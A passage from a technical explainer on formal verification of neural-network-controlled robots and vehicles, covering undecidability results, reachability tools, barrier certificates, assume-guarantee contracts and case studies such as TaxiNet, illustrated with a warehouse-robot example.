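The ReLU in the first formula is 1 only if the program is on line 1 and counter 0 is zero. In that case *p* changes from 1 to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is the jump. From (0, 0, 0) the loop goes to (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2) and so on. It never reaches line 2 and never repeats a state.

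Schilling and Zimmermann give such a construction for every two-counter machine. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, but the layers get wider as the program gets longer. The question is also undecidable for networks with a single wide hidden layer. To prove this, they place the six hidden layers side by side and use the loop to carry each layer's results to the next, so that seven rounds compute what one round did before. The number of inputs and outputs then grows with the program.

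They present the construction as mainly instructive, because researchers had known since the 1990s that networks fed their own output can run any program. Using a simpler controller does not get around the theorem. Schilling and other colleagues had already encoded two-counter machines in loops controlled by decision trees, which only compare variables with constants. Confining the robot to a small room does not help in an exact model either, because a number between 0 and 1 can still have unlimited digits. In 1991 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved undecidability for networks whose units only output values in that range.

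### Finding every collision, but not proving every safe robot

For many plants, the problem is still semi-decidable. A search can check whether the loop reaches a target state, such as a collision, in one round, then two, then three, so it eventually finds any possible collision.

This requires an algorithm for each fixed number of rounds, even though there may be infinitely many starting states. Schilling and Zimmermann use automata that read the binary digits of several numbers in parallel and accept if the numbers satisfy a given relation. To check that *x* + *y* = *z*, for example, an automaton needs to track little more than the carry. Such an automaton exists for every ReLU network. If one also exists for the plant, an algorithm can chain the two for any number of rounds and check whether a starting state leads to a target.

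The plants covered include those that follow a linear formula in each of finitely many modes. A warehouse robot that holds its acceleration *a* for a tenth of a second is one example, because its distance changes to *d* − 0.1*v* − 0.005*a* and its speed to *v* + 0.1*a*. It could have a second mode with weaker brakes for the wet part of the floor. Semi-decidability is the best possible result for this class, because the class includes the plant that copies its input.

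### Real computers are finite

No robot's computer has counters of unlimited size, so if the loop starts in one known state and has no outside influences, simulating it until a state repeats settles the question in principle, as with the capped parking bays. But even three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. At a billion rounds per second, the simulation could take 2.5 trillion years.

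Some loops repeat much sooner. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so counter 1 in the three-line program gets stuck there. The loop then repeats a state after about 34 million rounds, and a computer could show in well under a second that the rounded network never reaches line 2. But other programs are not guaranteed to repeat early. A model with exact motion also still has infinitely many states, because the distance to a pallet is not limited to 32-bit values even when the controller's memory is finite. The objection is correct about fully digital loops, but it does not give a usable method for them.

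The theorem means that a supplier who promises a correct yes or no for every network-controlled loop must have restricted the networks, the motion or the time. A particular robot may still be easy to verify. A few lines of algebra prove that the speed network at the start of this section never brings a robot from beyond 1 metre to within 1 metre. Even the three-line program has a simple invariant: counter 0 is zero and the line is 0 or 1.

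Many requirements also have a natural time limit. A robot that makes two decisions per second and crosses the passage within 40 seconds makes at most 80 decisions. If its motion is piecewise linear, it is decidable whether the robot hits anything on the way. The requirement that the fleet work safely for as long as the warehouse exists has no such limit.

### Several robots with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study loops with several agents, each controlled by a network that may carry numbers over from one decision to the next. A robot could use this memory to remember where a pallet is after a shelf hides it from view. Each agent observes only part of the situation, and the environment may react in more than one way, for example because of wind. The requirements are temporal-logic formulas built from linear inequalities.

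If every formula in the model is piecewise linear, bounded requirements, such as "the robot stops within ten steps", are decidable, but unbounded requirements are undecidable in general. To check a bounded requirement, a verifier uses a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each ReLU is active at each step. It then gives all the conditions to a solver for *mixed-integer linear programs*, linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time can grow exponentially.

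Hosseini and colleagues offer three partial methods for unbounded requirements. *Unrolling* checks all executions up to a chosen number of steps. *Lasso search* looks for an execution that returns to an earlier state, including the contents of every memory, without having reached its goal. It could then go round the same loop forever. The third method looks for an invariant. Each method can settle only certain answers, and may fail to settle even those:

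| Method | "Always" is true | "Always" is false | "Eventually" is true | "Eventually" is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasso search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invariant | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Lasso search can find a false loop when there are several starting states, because the pseudocode in the paper only checks whether the sets of states reached at two different times overlap. If robots start at 0 or 1 metres along the passage and advance 1 metre per step, position 1 occurs both at the start and after one step, even though no robot ever returns to an earlier position. An implementation therefore has to check that a single execution reaches the same state at both times, or it may report a robot as stuck when it is making progress.

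There are two ways to search for an invariant. One starts with the initial states and adds whatever the loop can reach in another step, until nothing new appears. If the robot with the small speed network starts anywhere between 1 and 3 metres from the obstacle, it is between 1 and 2 metres away after one decision. The second range lies inside the first, so the robot always stays between 1 and 3 metres away, which completes the proof. The other way starts with every conceivable state and works out which are still possible after one step, two steps and so on. Once all the remaining states meet the requirement, only the earlier steps need a separate check. Neither way works for the three-line program, because the first keeps adding new values of counter 1 and the second never rules out line 2.

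Hosseini and colleagues tested the methods on four standard simulations, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per problem.

- **A cart balancing a pole:** The requirement was that the pole always stays within a given angle, between 4.5 and 18 degrees. A network with two layers of 16 memory units passed, and each check took at most about 12 seconds. One with a single layer of 16 units failed within 3 seconds. For a single layer of 32 units, one check took more than two hours and two others ran out of time.
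- **A pendulum that has to swing upright:** The tool searched up to 20 steps ahead for an execution that never gets there. Some of the checks on the largest network ran out of time.
- **A lunar lander in wind:** The requirement was that the lander's angle is within a limit after a given number of steps, up to ten.
- **Two or four agents that have to cover landmarks:** The checks covered values of up to nine for the time limits in the formulas, and the time needed grew almost exponentially with them.

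The lander allows a comparison with two earlier methods. These are the times in seconds for an angle limit of 6 degrees:

| Steps ahead | Akintunde and others, 2019 | Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023 | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The new method is much faster for the first few steps, where bound propagation alone gives the answer. At ten steps it is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor for this limit, less than the roughly tenfold speedup suggested in the paper's summary. Ten steps cover only five seconds for a robot that decides twice a second. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the simulations with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results apply to the approximated versions.

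### Training a network to be the proof

An invariant covers unlimited time, but someone has to find it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a way to find one by training a second network, separate from the one that steers the robot, to serve as a certificate. One example is a barrier certificate, which must be negative at the start, never increase, and be zero or positive in every unsafe state.

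A learner trains the certificate on a sample of states and penalises it wherever it breaks one of the conditions. An SMT solver then searches the whole state space for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid for every state.

The small speed network shows why the solver is necessary. Suppose the robot starts at least 3 metres from the obstacle, and the learner proposes

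*B*(*d*) = ReLU(2 − *d*) − 1

This is −1 at the start and at least 1 in a collision, where *d* is 0 or less. At sampled distances of 0, 1, 3 and 4 metres, it doesn't increase with the robot's next move. But the solver finds a counterexample at 2 metres. The robot moves at 1 m/s and is at 1.5 metres half a second later, so *B* rises from −1 to −0.5. The learner adds this point and proposes

*B*(*d*) = ReLU(1 − *d*) − ½

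Now *B* is −½ for every distance of 1 metre or more. A robot in that range stays in it, and a robot closer than 1 metre does not move, so *B* never increases. The solver can confirm this for all distances, which proves that the robot never reaches the obstacle. The proof depends only on this final check, so nobody has to trust the training.

Abate explains that certificates for other requirements use other conditions. To prove that a robot makes progress, the certificate is a quantity that keeps falling until the robot reaches its goal, like the number of robots ahead of it in the queue. Fossil, a tool from Abate's group, can also train the controller and the certificate together, so that it finds a controller that is easier to prove safe.

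The solver limits how large a system can be verified, because exact checks slow down as the number of variables and the size of the networks grow. Abate calls for more scalable methods and mentions recent work that replaces the solver with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples. That may work for larger systems, but it does not rule out every violation. A failure to find a certificate is also inconclusive, because the training may have gone badly. Abate's overview gives no success rates, so it does not show how often the method works on a new robot.

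### Following sets of states around the loop

Reachability tools over-approximate the set of possible states one step at a time, as they do for robots without learning, so they don't need to search for a certificate. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the exact sets generally can't be computed for neural controllers and nonlinear motion.

Suppose the robot with the small speed network starts between 2 and 3 metres from the obstacle. The simplest method uses separate intervals for distance and speed. The speed is between 1 and 2 m/s, so the robot moves between 0.5 and 1 metre before its next decision. The method therefore has to include the case where the robot starts at 2 metres and moves 1 metre, although the network commands 2 m/s only at 3 metres.

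| Decisions | Actual distance | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 m | 2 to 3 m |
| 1 | 1.5 to 2 m | 1 to 2.5 m |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1.5 m | 0.25 to 2.5 m |
| 3 | 1.125 to 1.25 m | −0.5 to 2.5 m |

After three decisions, the calculated range includes a collision, although the real range has shrunk to an eighth of its original width. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, call this the *wrapping effect*. A tool that analyzes the network and a tool that analyzes the robot's motion can each be precise alone, but if one simply passes its output ranges to the other, the combined result can be loose after a few steps.

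Better tools preserve the connection between distance and speed. In this example, they can record that *v* = *d* − 1 for distances between 1 and 3 metres. The next distance is then (*d* + 1)/2, which gives the exact range. Larger networks have no such simple formula, so many tools use a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial plus an error band. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network and following the motion, and uses Taylor models for both to preserve the connection.

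Even Taylor models can fail abruptly. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) applied an existing tool to a system with two variables, each starting between 0.7 and 0.9. The error band for the network grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. The error band for the motion grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the loss of precision came from the network.

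### What the tools can verify in 2026

An annual competition compares these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four of them on 12 benchmarks. These are some of the times, in seconds, for three of the tools. A dash means that the tool did not settle the case or that the report lists no result.

| Task | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
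|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance from a braking car | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Robot drives round an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 412 | 135 | – |
| Same task, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor climbs to a given height | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | – | 67 | 825 |
| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | 40 s | – | – | – |

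The braking car is similar to one warehouse robot following another. Its network has five inputs and makes a decision every tenth of a second, and the proof covers five seconds, or 50 decisions. The proof applies to only one manoeuvre, which begins with the cars about 80 to 100 metres apart and at nearly fixed speeds, so an operator would need many such proofs to cover normal traffic.

No tool is best on every problem. CORA took half a minute on the quadrotor, compared with almost an hour for CROWN-Reach, but it did not settle the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach did. Since all the tools aim to be sound, an operator can run several and use the first proof that any of them produces.

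The tools often succeed only after dividing the set of starting states into smaller boxes. CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for the standard obstacle controller and 1,024 for the quadrotor. This quickly becomes impractical with more variables, because dividing the range of each of 12 variables into ten would make a trillion boxes. Another option is to verify a smaller set of starting states. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor for ranges of starting positions and speeds a hundredth as wide as the original ones. With six uncertain variables, the smaller set has a trillionth of the original volume.

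Nobody verified the docking benchmark. The spacecraft seemed to behave well in simulations, but CORA's calculated set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the spacecraft's speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance, rather than to the network. They also report that the solved cases have hardly changed since 2025. The main progress was in running time, which JuliaReach cut from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum.

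The model also has to include how often the controller updates its command. The fourth tool, immrax, models the updates as continuous. With continuous updates, the controller for a single pendulum violates its requirement. The other three tools proved that the same controller meets the requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. A company that changes a robot's update rate therefore needs a new proof, even if the network stays the same.

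Training can make a larger difference than the choice of tool. The two controllers for the obstacle task are the same size, but the developers trained one on whole sets of uncertain states instead of single states, and CORA verified that one about 180 times as fast as the other. Tian and colleagues go further and add a layer that gives every state within a small box the same representation. The network then outputs one command per box, so a tool can run it once for each box instead of bounding its output. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also uses controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many regions, and turns a failed verification into constraints for repairing the controller.

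Other recent work improves the search. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to the whole loop, but still fixes the number of steps in advance. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calculates backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the start. The backward set contains only states from which the robot is certain to reach its goal. If the whole forward set lies inside the backward set, the proof can stop before the errors in the forward calculation grow too large.

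### What a camera adds

The networks in the 2026 competition have about a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs, far fewer inputs than a camera image needs. Verifying a camera-steered robot in a closed loop also requires a model of the image the camera would record from every position the robot can reach.

An operator can verify the control loop without including images by assuming a limit on the measurement error. Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. In the worst case, the estimate is always 0.2 metres too high, and the small speed network stops the robot 0.8 metres from the obstacle instead of 1 metre. The proof is as short as before. It shows that whenever the robot is at least 0.8 metres away, it is still at least 0.8 metres away after the next decision.

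This works for inaccurate measurements but not for a pallet that the camera misses. If the robot is 2 metres from the pallet and the system reports a clear path, the network commands 2 m/s. After one missed detection the robot is 1 metre away, and after a second it hits the pallet. The assumption therefore has to limit how long the camera can miss an obstacle, as well as how far its estimates can be off. A test on separate images does not measure how long a miss lasts, because the robot may record nearly the same image at its next decision and miss the pallet again.

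A network that generates images can model the camera, so that the proof includes it. If this generator uses only ReLUs, the methods for loops apply to the generator, the image network and the speed controller together. But lighting and background can change during the drive. If four numbers describe the surroundings, as in the benchmark that generates images of a vehicle, and they can change at each decision, then 50 decisions add 200 uncertain quantities. Keeping the four numbers constant makes the calculation easier, but the proof then doesn't cover a robot that drives from a dark aisle into sunlight.

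## Combining proofs of parts, including parts built by others

A company can prove a control loop safe without knowing how the camera works if the proof treats the camera as a device with limited error. The warehouse operator needs to prove properties of the parts separately in this way and then combine the results, because each robot contains parts from several suppliers, the companies keep their software secret, and a single model of the whole warehouse would be too large to check.

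### Contracts

A *contract* states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) defines it more generally as two sets, the implementations that fulfil it and the environments in which they have to work. A contract is useless if either set is empty, as with the mistyped stopping requirement whose assumption nothing could satisfy.

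Usually a contract consists of an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G*, and a component fulfils it if *A* → *G* holds in every execution. Two operations make contracts useful:

- **Refinement** determines when one component may replace another. A contract refines an older one if it assumes no more and still guarantees at least as much wherever the old assumption holds. A camera with a smaller error refines the old camera's contract. A camera that is more accurate but needs bright lamps does not, if the old one also worked in dim aisles.
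- **Composition** produces a contract for several components together. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the full promises *A*₁ → *G*₁ and *A*₂ → *G*₂. The combined contract guarantees *P*₁ ∧ *P*₂ and assumes *P*₁ ∧ *P*₂ → *A*₁ ∧ *A*₂. The surroundings only have to provide what the components do not provide for each other. *Quantitative Contract Based Synthesis and Verification for CPS Security* gives the same formula in a slightly different form.

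Benveniste and colleagues want contracts to let suppliers work independently and to make clear who is responsible for what. They cite industry figures from 2008 in which 63% of automotive integration, testing and verification tasks were delayed, a higher share than in any other phase. Contracts can reveal a mismatch between two parts before anyone builds them.

### When to brake

A robot at 2 m/s needs 2.4 metres to stop, including its reaction time. It has to judge the distance from its camera, so the operator collects three contracts:

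| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and its network | The obstacle is stationary and at least 20 cm high | Every 0.1 seconds, it reports the distance with an error of at most 0.3 m |
| Control program | A report arrives every 0.1 seconds | It commands full braking at the first report of 2.9 m or less |
| Motor and brakes | The floor is dry | The speed never exceeds 2 m/s, and the robot stops within 2.4 m of the command |

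The figure of 2.9 metres is the sum of the stopping distance, the camera's error and the distance the robot travels between two reports:

2.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.9

To see that this is enough, suppose the camera reports slightly more than 2.9 metres and the robot drives on. The true distance is then more than 2.6 metres. The robot covers at most 0.2 metres before the next report, so more than 2.4 metres remain. If the new report is 2.9 metres or less, the robot brakes in time. Otherwise it drives on and the same argument applies. The proof assumes only that the first report comes while the obstacle is more than 2.4 metres away.

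A limit of 2.8 metres would be too low. The camera could report 2.81 metres when the true distance is 2.51, and at the next report only 2.31 metres would be left.

The proof doesn't refer to the camera's network, so the supplier can keep the network secret. The supplier can also update it without anyone having to verify the whole system again, as long as the new version fulfils the same contract, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). However, the robot is somewhat more cautious than necessary, because the calculation adds up worst cases that rarely coincide. When the camera underestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the robot brakes at a true distance of 3.2 metres and stops 0.8 metres short.

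### When each part relies on the other

In the braking example, the control program relies on the camera, but not the other way around. Often, components rely on each other. Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications* (1993) that combining their proofs is then delicate, because each component has to behave correctly only if its environment does, and that environment includes the other components.

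Suppose the gate's supplier promises that at most one permission is in force at a time, provided that no robot enters without permission. A robot that does so still triggers the exit sensor when it leaves, and the gate wrongly registers the passage as free. The robots' supplier promises that no robot enters without permission, provided that at most one permission is in force at a time. With two in force, a robot's radio might confuse them. The two promises together don't establish either property if they are plain "if … then" statements about a whole execution. Both are true in a warehouse where the gate issues two permissions at once and robots enter without permission, because each promise's condition is then false.

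The promises become useful if each supplier adds a time step: if the other side has behaved correctly up to now, mine will behave correctly for at least one more step. The proof is then an induction:

- At the start, nobody has entered and no permission is in force, so both sides have behaved correctly.
- If both have behaved correctly up to step *n*, both assumptions hold up to step *n*, so both sides also behave correctly at step *n* + 1.

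Neither side can be the first to fail, so neither ever fails. According to *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy used induction over time to justify circular rules in 1981. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport give another reason to use the "one step longer" form. Without it, a robot could collide with something in the morning and still meet its specification because a box fell in the afternoon.

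The induction works only for safety properties, because any violation of a safety property has a first moment at which it occurs. For liveness properties, circular reasoning can fail. For example, suppose robots A and B face each other in an aisle, and each is programmed to move aside once the other has moved. A's promise is that it will eventually move if B does, and B's promise is that it will eventually move if A does. If both robots wait forever, both promises are true, and there is no moment at which either was broken.

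The composition formula gives the combined assumption (*b* → *a*) ∧ (*a* → *b*) → *a* ∧ *b*, which is false only when neither robot moves. The two contracts together therefore assume that at least one robot moves, but neither guarantees it. Adding a deadline does not help, because "I move within five seconds of the other" is a safety property that two robots standing still satisfy. Breaking the circle does help, for example by requiring the robot with the lower serial number to move first unconditionally.

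There are sound rules for liveness too. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) mentions Stark's rule for non-circular promises and McMillan's for circular ones. *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) gives a condition under which circular reasoning is valid for refinement, and applies its method to a protocol for tree-shaped networks. However, *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound rules that engineers had used on large systems cannot prove certain true statements, most of them about liveness. It also presents a circular rule that is both sound and complete.

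### Four robots at a crossing

Even if every contract is correct, together they can also omit something the operator needs. Suppose four robots reach a crossing at once, one from each direction, and each gives way to the robot on its right. The robot from the south waits for the one from the east, which waits for the one from the north, which waits for the one from the west, which waits for the first. All four wait forever even though each follows its rule.

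With three robots, one always has nobody on its right and can go, so tests with up to three robots would never reveal the deadlock. Checking each robot's contract separately wouldn't reveal it either, because a robot that stands still never fails to give way. The robots have to be checked together. This is easy for one crossing. If each robot is approaching, waiting, crossing or gone, there are only 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and a model checker finds the deadlock immediately. For a warehouse with dozens of crossings, the number of combinations again grows exponentially.

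It is often better to change the design to prevent the deadlock, then prove that the new design works. An extra rule that the robot from the north goes first when all four are waiting breaks the circle of waiting. With this rule, though, each robot needs to know about all four directions, not just what it sees to its right.

### Owners who may do anything

An operator may not want to trust other companies' contracts at all. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) defines an open system as one whose environment neither it nor its implementor controls, and adds that no system works as intended if its environment is hostile enough. A proof therefore still needs some assumptions, such as a top speed or a barrier that no robot can break. Within those limits, it can allow the other robots to behave in any way.

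Checking requirements about every execution, such as exclusion, needs no new method. An ordinary model checker can check them on an over-approximation, a model that includes every move the other robots could make.

Requirements about what remains possible are different. One example is "robot A can always still get to the charger". Suppose another company's robot B has parked in front of the charger and may either drive away or stay. An ordinary model checker finds an execution in which B drives away and A gets through, so it reports that the requirement is true. But B's owner may have programmed it to stay there forever, in which case A can't reach the charger.

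Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced *module checking* in 1996 to deal with this. The requirement must hold however the environment restricts its own choices, including the case in which B never leaves. There may be infinitely many ways to restrict them, which makes the problem harder:

| Kind of requirement | Ordinary model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
| About every execution (linear temporal logic) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
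| About possible continuations (the logic CTL) | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any mixture of the two (the logic CTL*) | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

An EXPTIME-complete problem needs exponential time in the worst case, and a 2EXPTIME-complete one needs doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. The extra time comes mainly from the length of the requirement. For a fixed requirement, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the model. Most requirements are short, so module checking is less impractical than it looks from the table, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

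### Whether suitable controllers exist

So far, the task has been to check controllers that somebody has already written. This is decidable if each controller and the surroundings have finitely many states, even when each controller sees only part of the situation. An operator might prefer to ask whether any suitable controllers exist. For example, if each end of the passage has a gate with its own camera, and the gates cannot communicate, the operator might ask whether any pair of gate programs meets a given requirement whatever the robots do.

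Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. In simplified form, their proof uses a requirement that makes the gate controllers simulate a computing machine. The environment signals each controller separately to output the machine's successive configurations. If both controllers are at the same step, their outputs must match. If one is a step ahead, its output must follow from the other's by the machine's rules. Neither controller can detect how far the other has got, so the only strategy guaranteed to meet the requirement is to simulate the machine correctly. If the requirement also includes the condition that the machine eventually halts, suitable controllers exist exactly when it does.

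The problem is difficult because the controllers might need unlimited memory. If their memory is capped, an algorithm can try every program. A controller with four states, one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output can be built in 8⁸ ways, or about 17 million, so there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ways to build a pair of gates. With ten states, a single gate already has about 10²⁶ possibilities. The question is also decidable if the controllers form a hierarchy in which each one knows everything the next one knows, but every extra controller can add another exponential to the running time. In practice, giving the two gates a radio link or using one gate program for both ends is usually easier.

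### A learned camera on an airport taxiway

The best-known contract-based proofs about a learned camera component concern TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The 24-layer network takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead.

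Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed putting contracts around neural networks but did not explain how to derive such a contract from a requirement on the whole vehicle. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, found a way to calculate one. They required an aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never to point more than 35 degrees away from it.

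Their program first allows the network to output anything and searches a model of the controller and the aircraft for every way to violate a limit. It then works backwards from these failures and forbids the estimates that make them unavoidable. The result is the *weakest assumption*, which permits exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

The network can be wrong and still satisfy this assumption. The simplest version of the model has three positions and three headings, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. The controller turns left for three of the nine outputs, so any of those three satisfies the assumption, although two are wrong.

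The true position is unknown during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated a stricter assumption that refers only to the network's outputs. For the simplest model, which has three positions and 99 states, this assumption has 7 states. For a model with 101 positions and 92,709 states, the assumption has 301 states and took 81.5 seconds to calculate. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, which does not use the network's internal structure.

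Nobody has proved that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible. Instead, they use a monitor that aborts the run when the network's outputs violate the assumption. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system stays within both limits. It also showed that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The proof also depends on a model in which the aircraft has a limited number of positions and three headings.

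A network's error rate depends heavily on the conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that the neural network TaxiNet estimated an aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate probabilistic model for each lighting condition and calculated the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far in two successive stretches of 20 time steps. The calculation assumed a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft started on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

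| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

A contract for this network needs to include the lighting among its assumptions, because the pooled figure describes neither a sunny day nor a dark evening. Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for combining many stretches in any order. If the error probability in each stretch is at most ε, and each stretch ends with the aircraft meeting the starting condition of the next, the probability of any error over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 1% and 100 stretches, this bound is about 63%.

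Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, separate two requirements on a contract for perception. *Correctness* means that the vehicle is safe whenever the camera's estimates stay within the contract's limits, and it can be proved. *Conformance* means that the estimates do stay within those limits, which engineers can usually only check on data. In the warehouse, the calculation of 2.9 metres concerns correctness, and the claim that the camera's error is at most 0.3 metres concerns conformance.

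Miao and colleagues used limits learned from data to make a simulated car respond to the most dangerous situation consistent with its camera's output. This prevented accidents in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios and increased the average driving time by only 2.8%. They attribute the accidents in the other 12 to failures of conformance.

### Joining different kinds of proof

The braking contracts were easy to combine because they all used metres and seconds. Other proofs about the warehouse have less in common. The gate's proof is about steps that have no duration, the braking proof uses continuous time, and a proof about a network covers a single calculation. Luckcuck notes that the parts of a robot come from different engineering fields, each with its own verification methods, so no single method is likely to suit them all.

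The same word can then mean different things in different proofs. Suppose the motion proof tracks the front of a robot one metre long and shows that it leaves the passage. In the gate's proof, "leaves" is a single step after which the passage is empty. When the robot's front crosses the line, the rest of it is still inside, and the gate may admit a robot waiting at that end. Both proofs are correct, but they cannot be combined as they stand. Someone has to define "leaves" once, for example as the moment when the robot's back crosses the line, and show that both models use that definition.

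*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses one contract language for all parts but accepts different kinds of evidence for each contract, such as a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, simulated tests, or an assumption like a supplier's guarantee. The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking and three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three values, which is accurate whenever two of the three are. If the radar measures 20 metres, the laser 21 and the camera 60, the median is 21.

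Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations. In those, a proof covers perception and no tests are necessary, so the tool could spend all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% at the same confidence for tests of the car as a whole. In a similar study of a drone, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes, whereas the proofs for the car had taken people significant time.

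The tool combines probabilities by adding the parts' maximum failure rates. If perception fails in at most 5% of cases and the brakes in at most 1%, at least one fails in at most 6%, so the whole works in at least 94%. This is sound even if the failures are related, but the guarantee weakens quickly as parts are added. For a hundred parts that each work in 99.9% of cases, the tool guarantees only 90%. Vin and colleagues note that they tested simulated vehicles, and they leave the difference from real ones to future work.

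Suppliers' guarantees may be wrong, and competing companies may refuse to show how their parts work. In *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) describe this problem in cars. They propose using the published contracts to verify that the parts fit together, then monitoring each part on the road to check that it meets its contract. They had not yet tried this on their own test car, and they warn that the assumptions are hard to guarantee in practice.

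### Systems that assemble themselves

In some systems, nobody decides in advance which parts will be combined. *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System* (Esterle, Porter and Woodcock, 2021) describes four robots with the same owner that are supposed to join into a given shape. After three of them have connected, a robot with a different owner attaches itself in the remaining place. The shape is complete, but the three robots may not register this because they are expecting a fourth of their own kind. If the fourth robot then attaches itself too, the shape is wrong.

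An outside observer with a camera could check the structure's shape. Its stability is harder to check because it depends on the unfamiliar robot's motors and joints, and the other robots have only that robot's reports about them. Esterle and colleagues therefore want robots to exchange information about their abilities in a form they all interpret the same way. They envisage a chain of verification tools with sound interfaces between them, but had not built one.

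Contracts offer a partial solution. If the proof about the structure assigns a contract to each place, a newcomer may take a place when its own contract refines that place's contract. A computer can often check this when the newcomer arrives, although refinement is undecidable for some contract languages. The check covers only the newcomer's published contract, so somebody still has to establish that the newcomer fulfils it. Its owner could supply a proof about its program for the others to check, but they would also need evidence that the robot is running that program.

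Software can reassemble itself too, by replacing one of its parts while the others keep running. Esterle and colleagues point out that the new part and the others may then be in a combination of states that nobody has tested. In the warehouse example, the invariant is true at the start because the gate is free and nobody is crossing. If the operator installs a new gate program while a robot is in the passage, and the program starts with the gate marked as free, it may admit a second robot. This can happen even if the new program has been proved to enforce exclusion, because the proof assumes that the passage starts empty. To keep the invariant true when the new program takes over, the operator can wait until the passage is empty before making the change, or transfer the old program's record of whether the gate is taken.

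## Verifying a fleet whose size and links change

An operator can safely install a new gate program by waiting until the passage is empty, but does not choose when robots join or leave. A proof about the fleet therefore has to hold for any number of robots, as the proof of the gate invariant already does. Requirements that depend on how robots react to each other are harder to verify, even if the fleet does not change after the system starts.

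### Every number of robots

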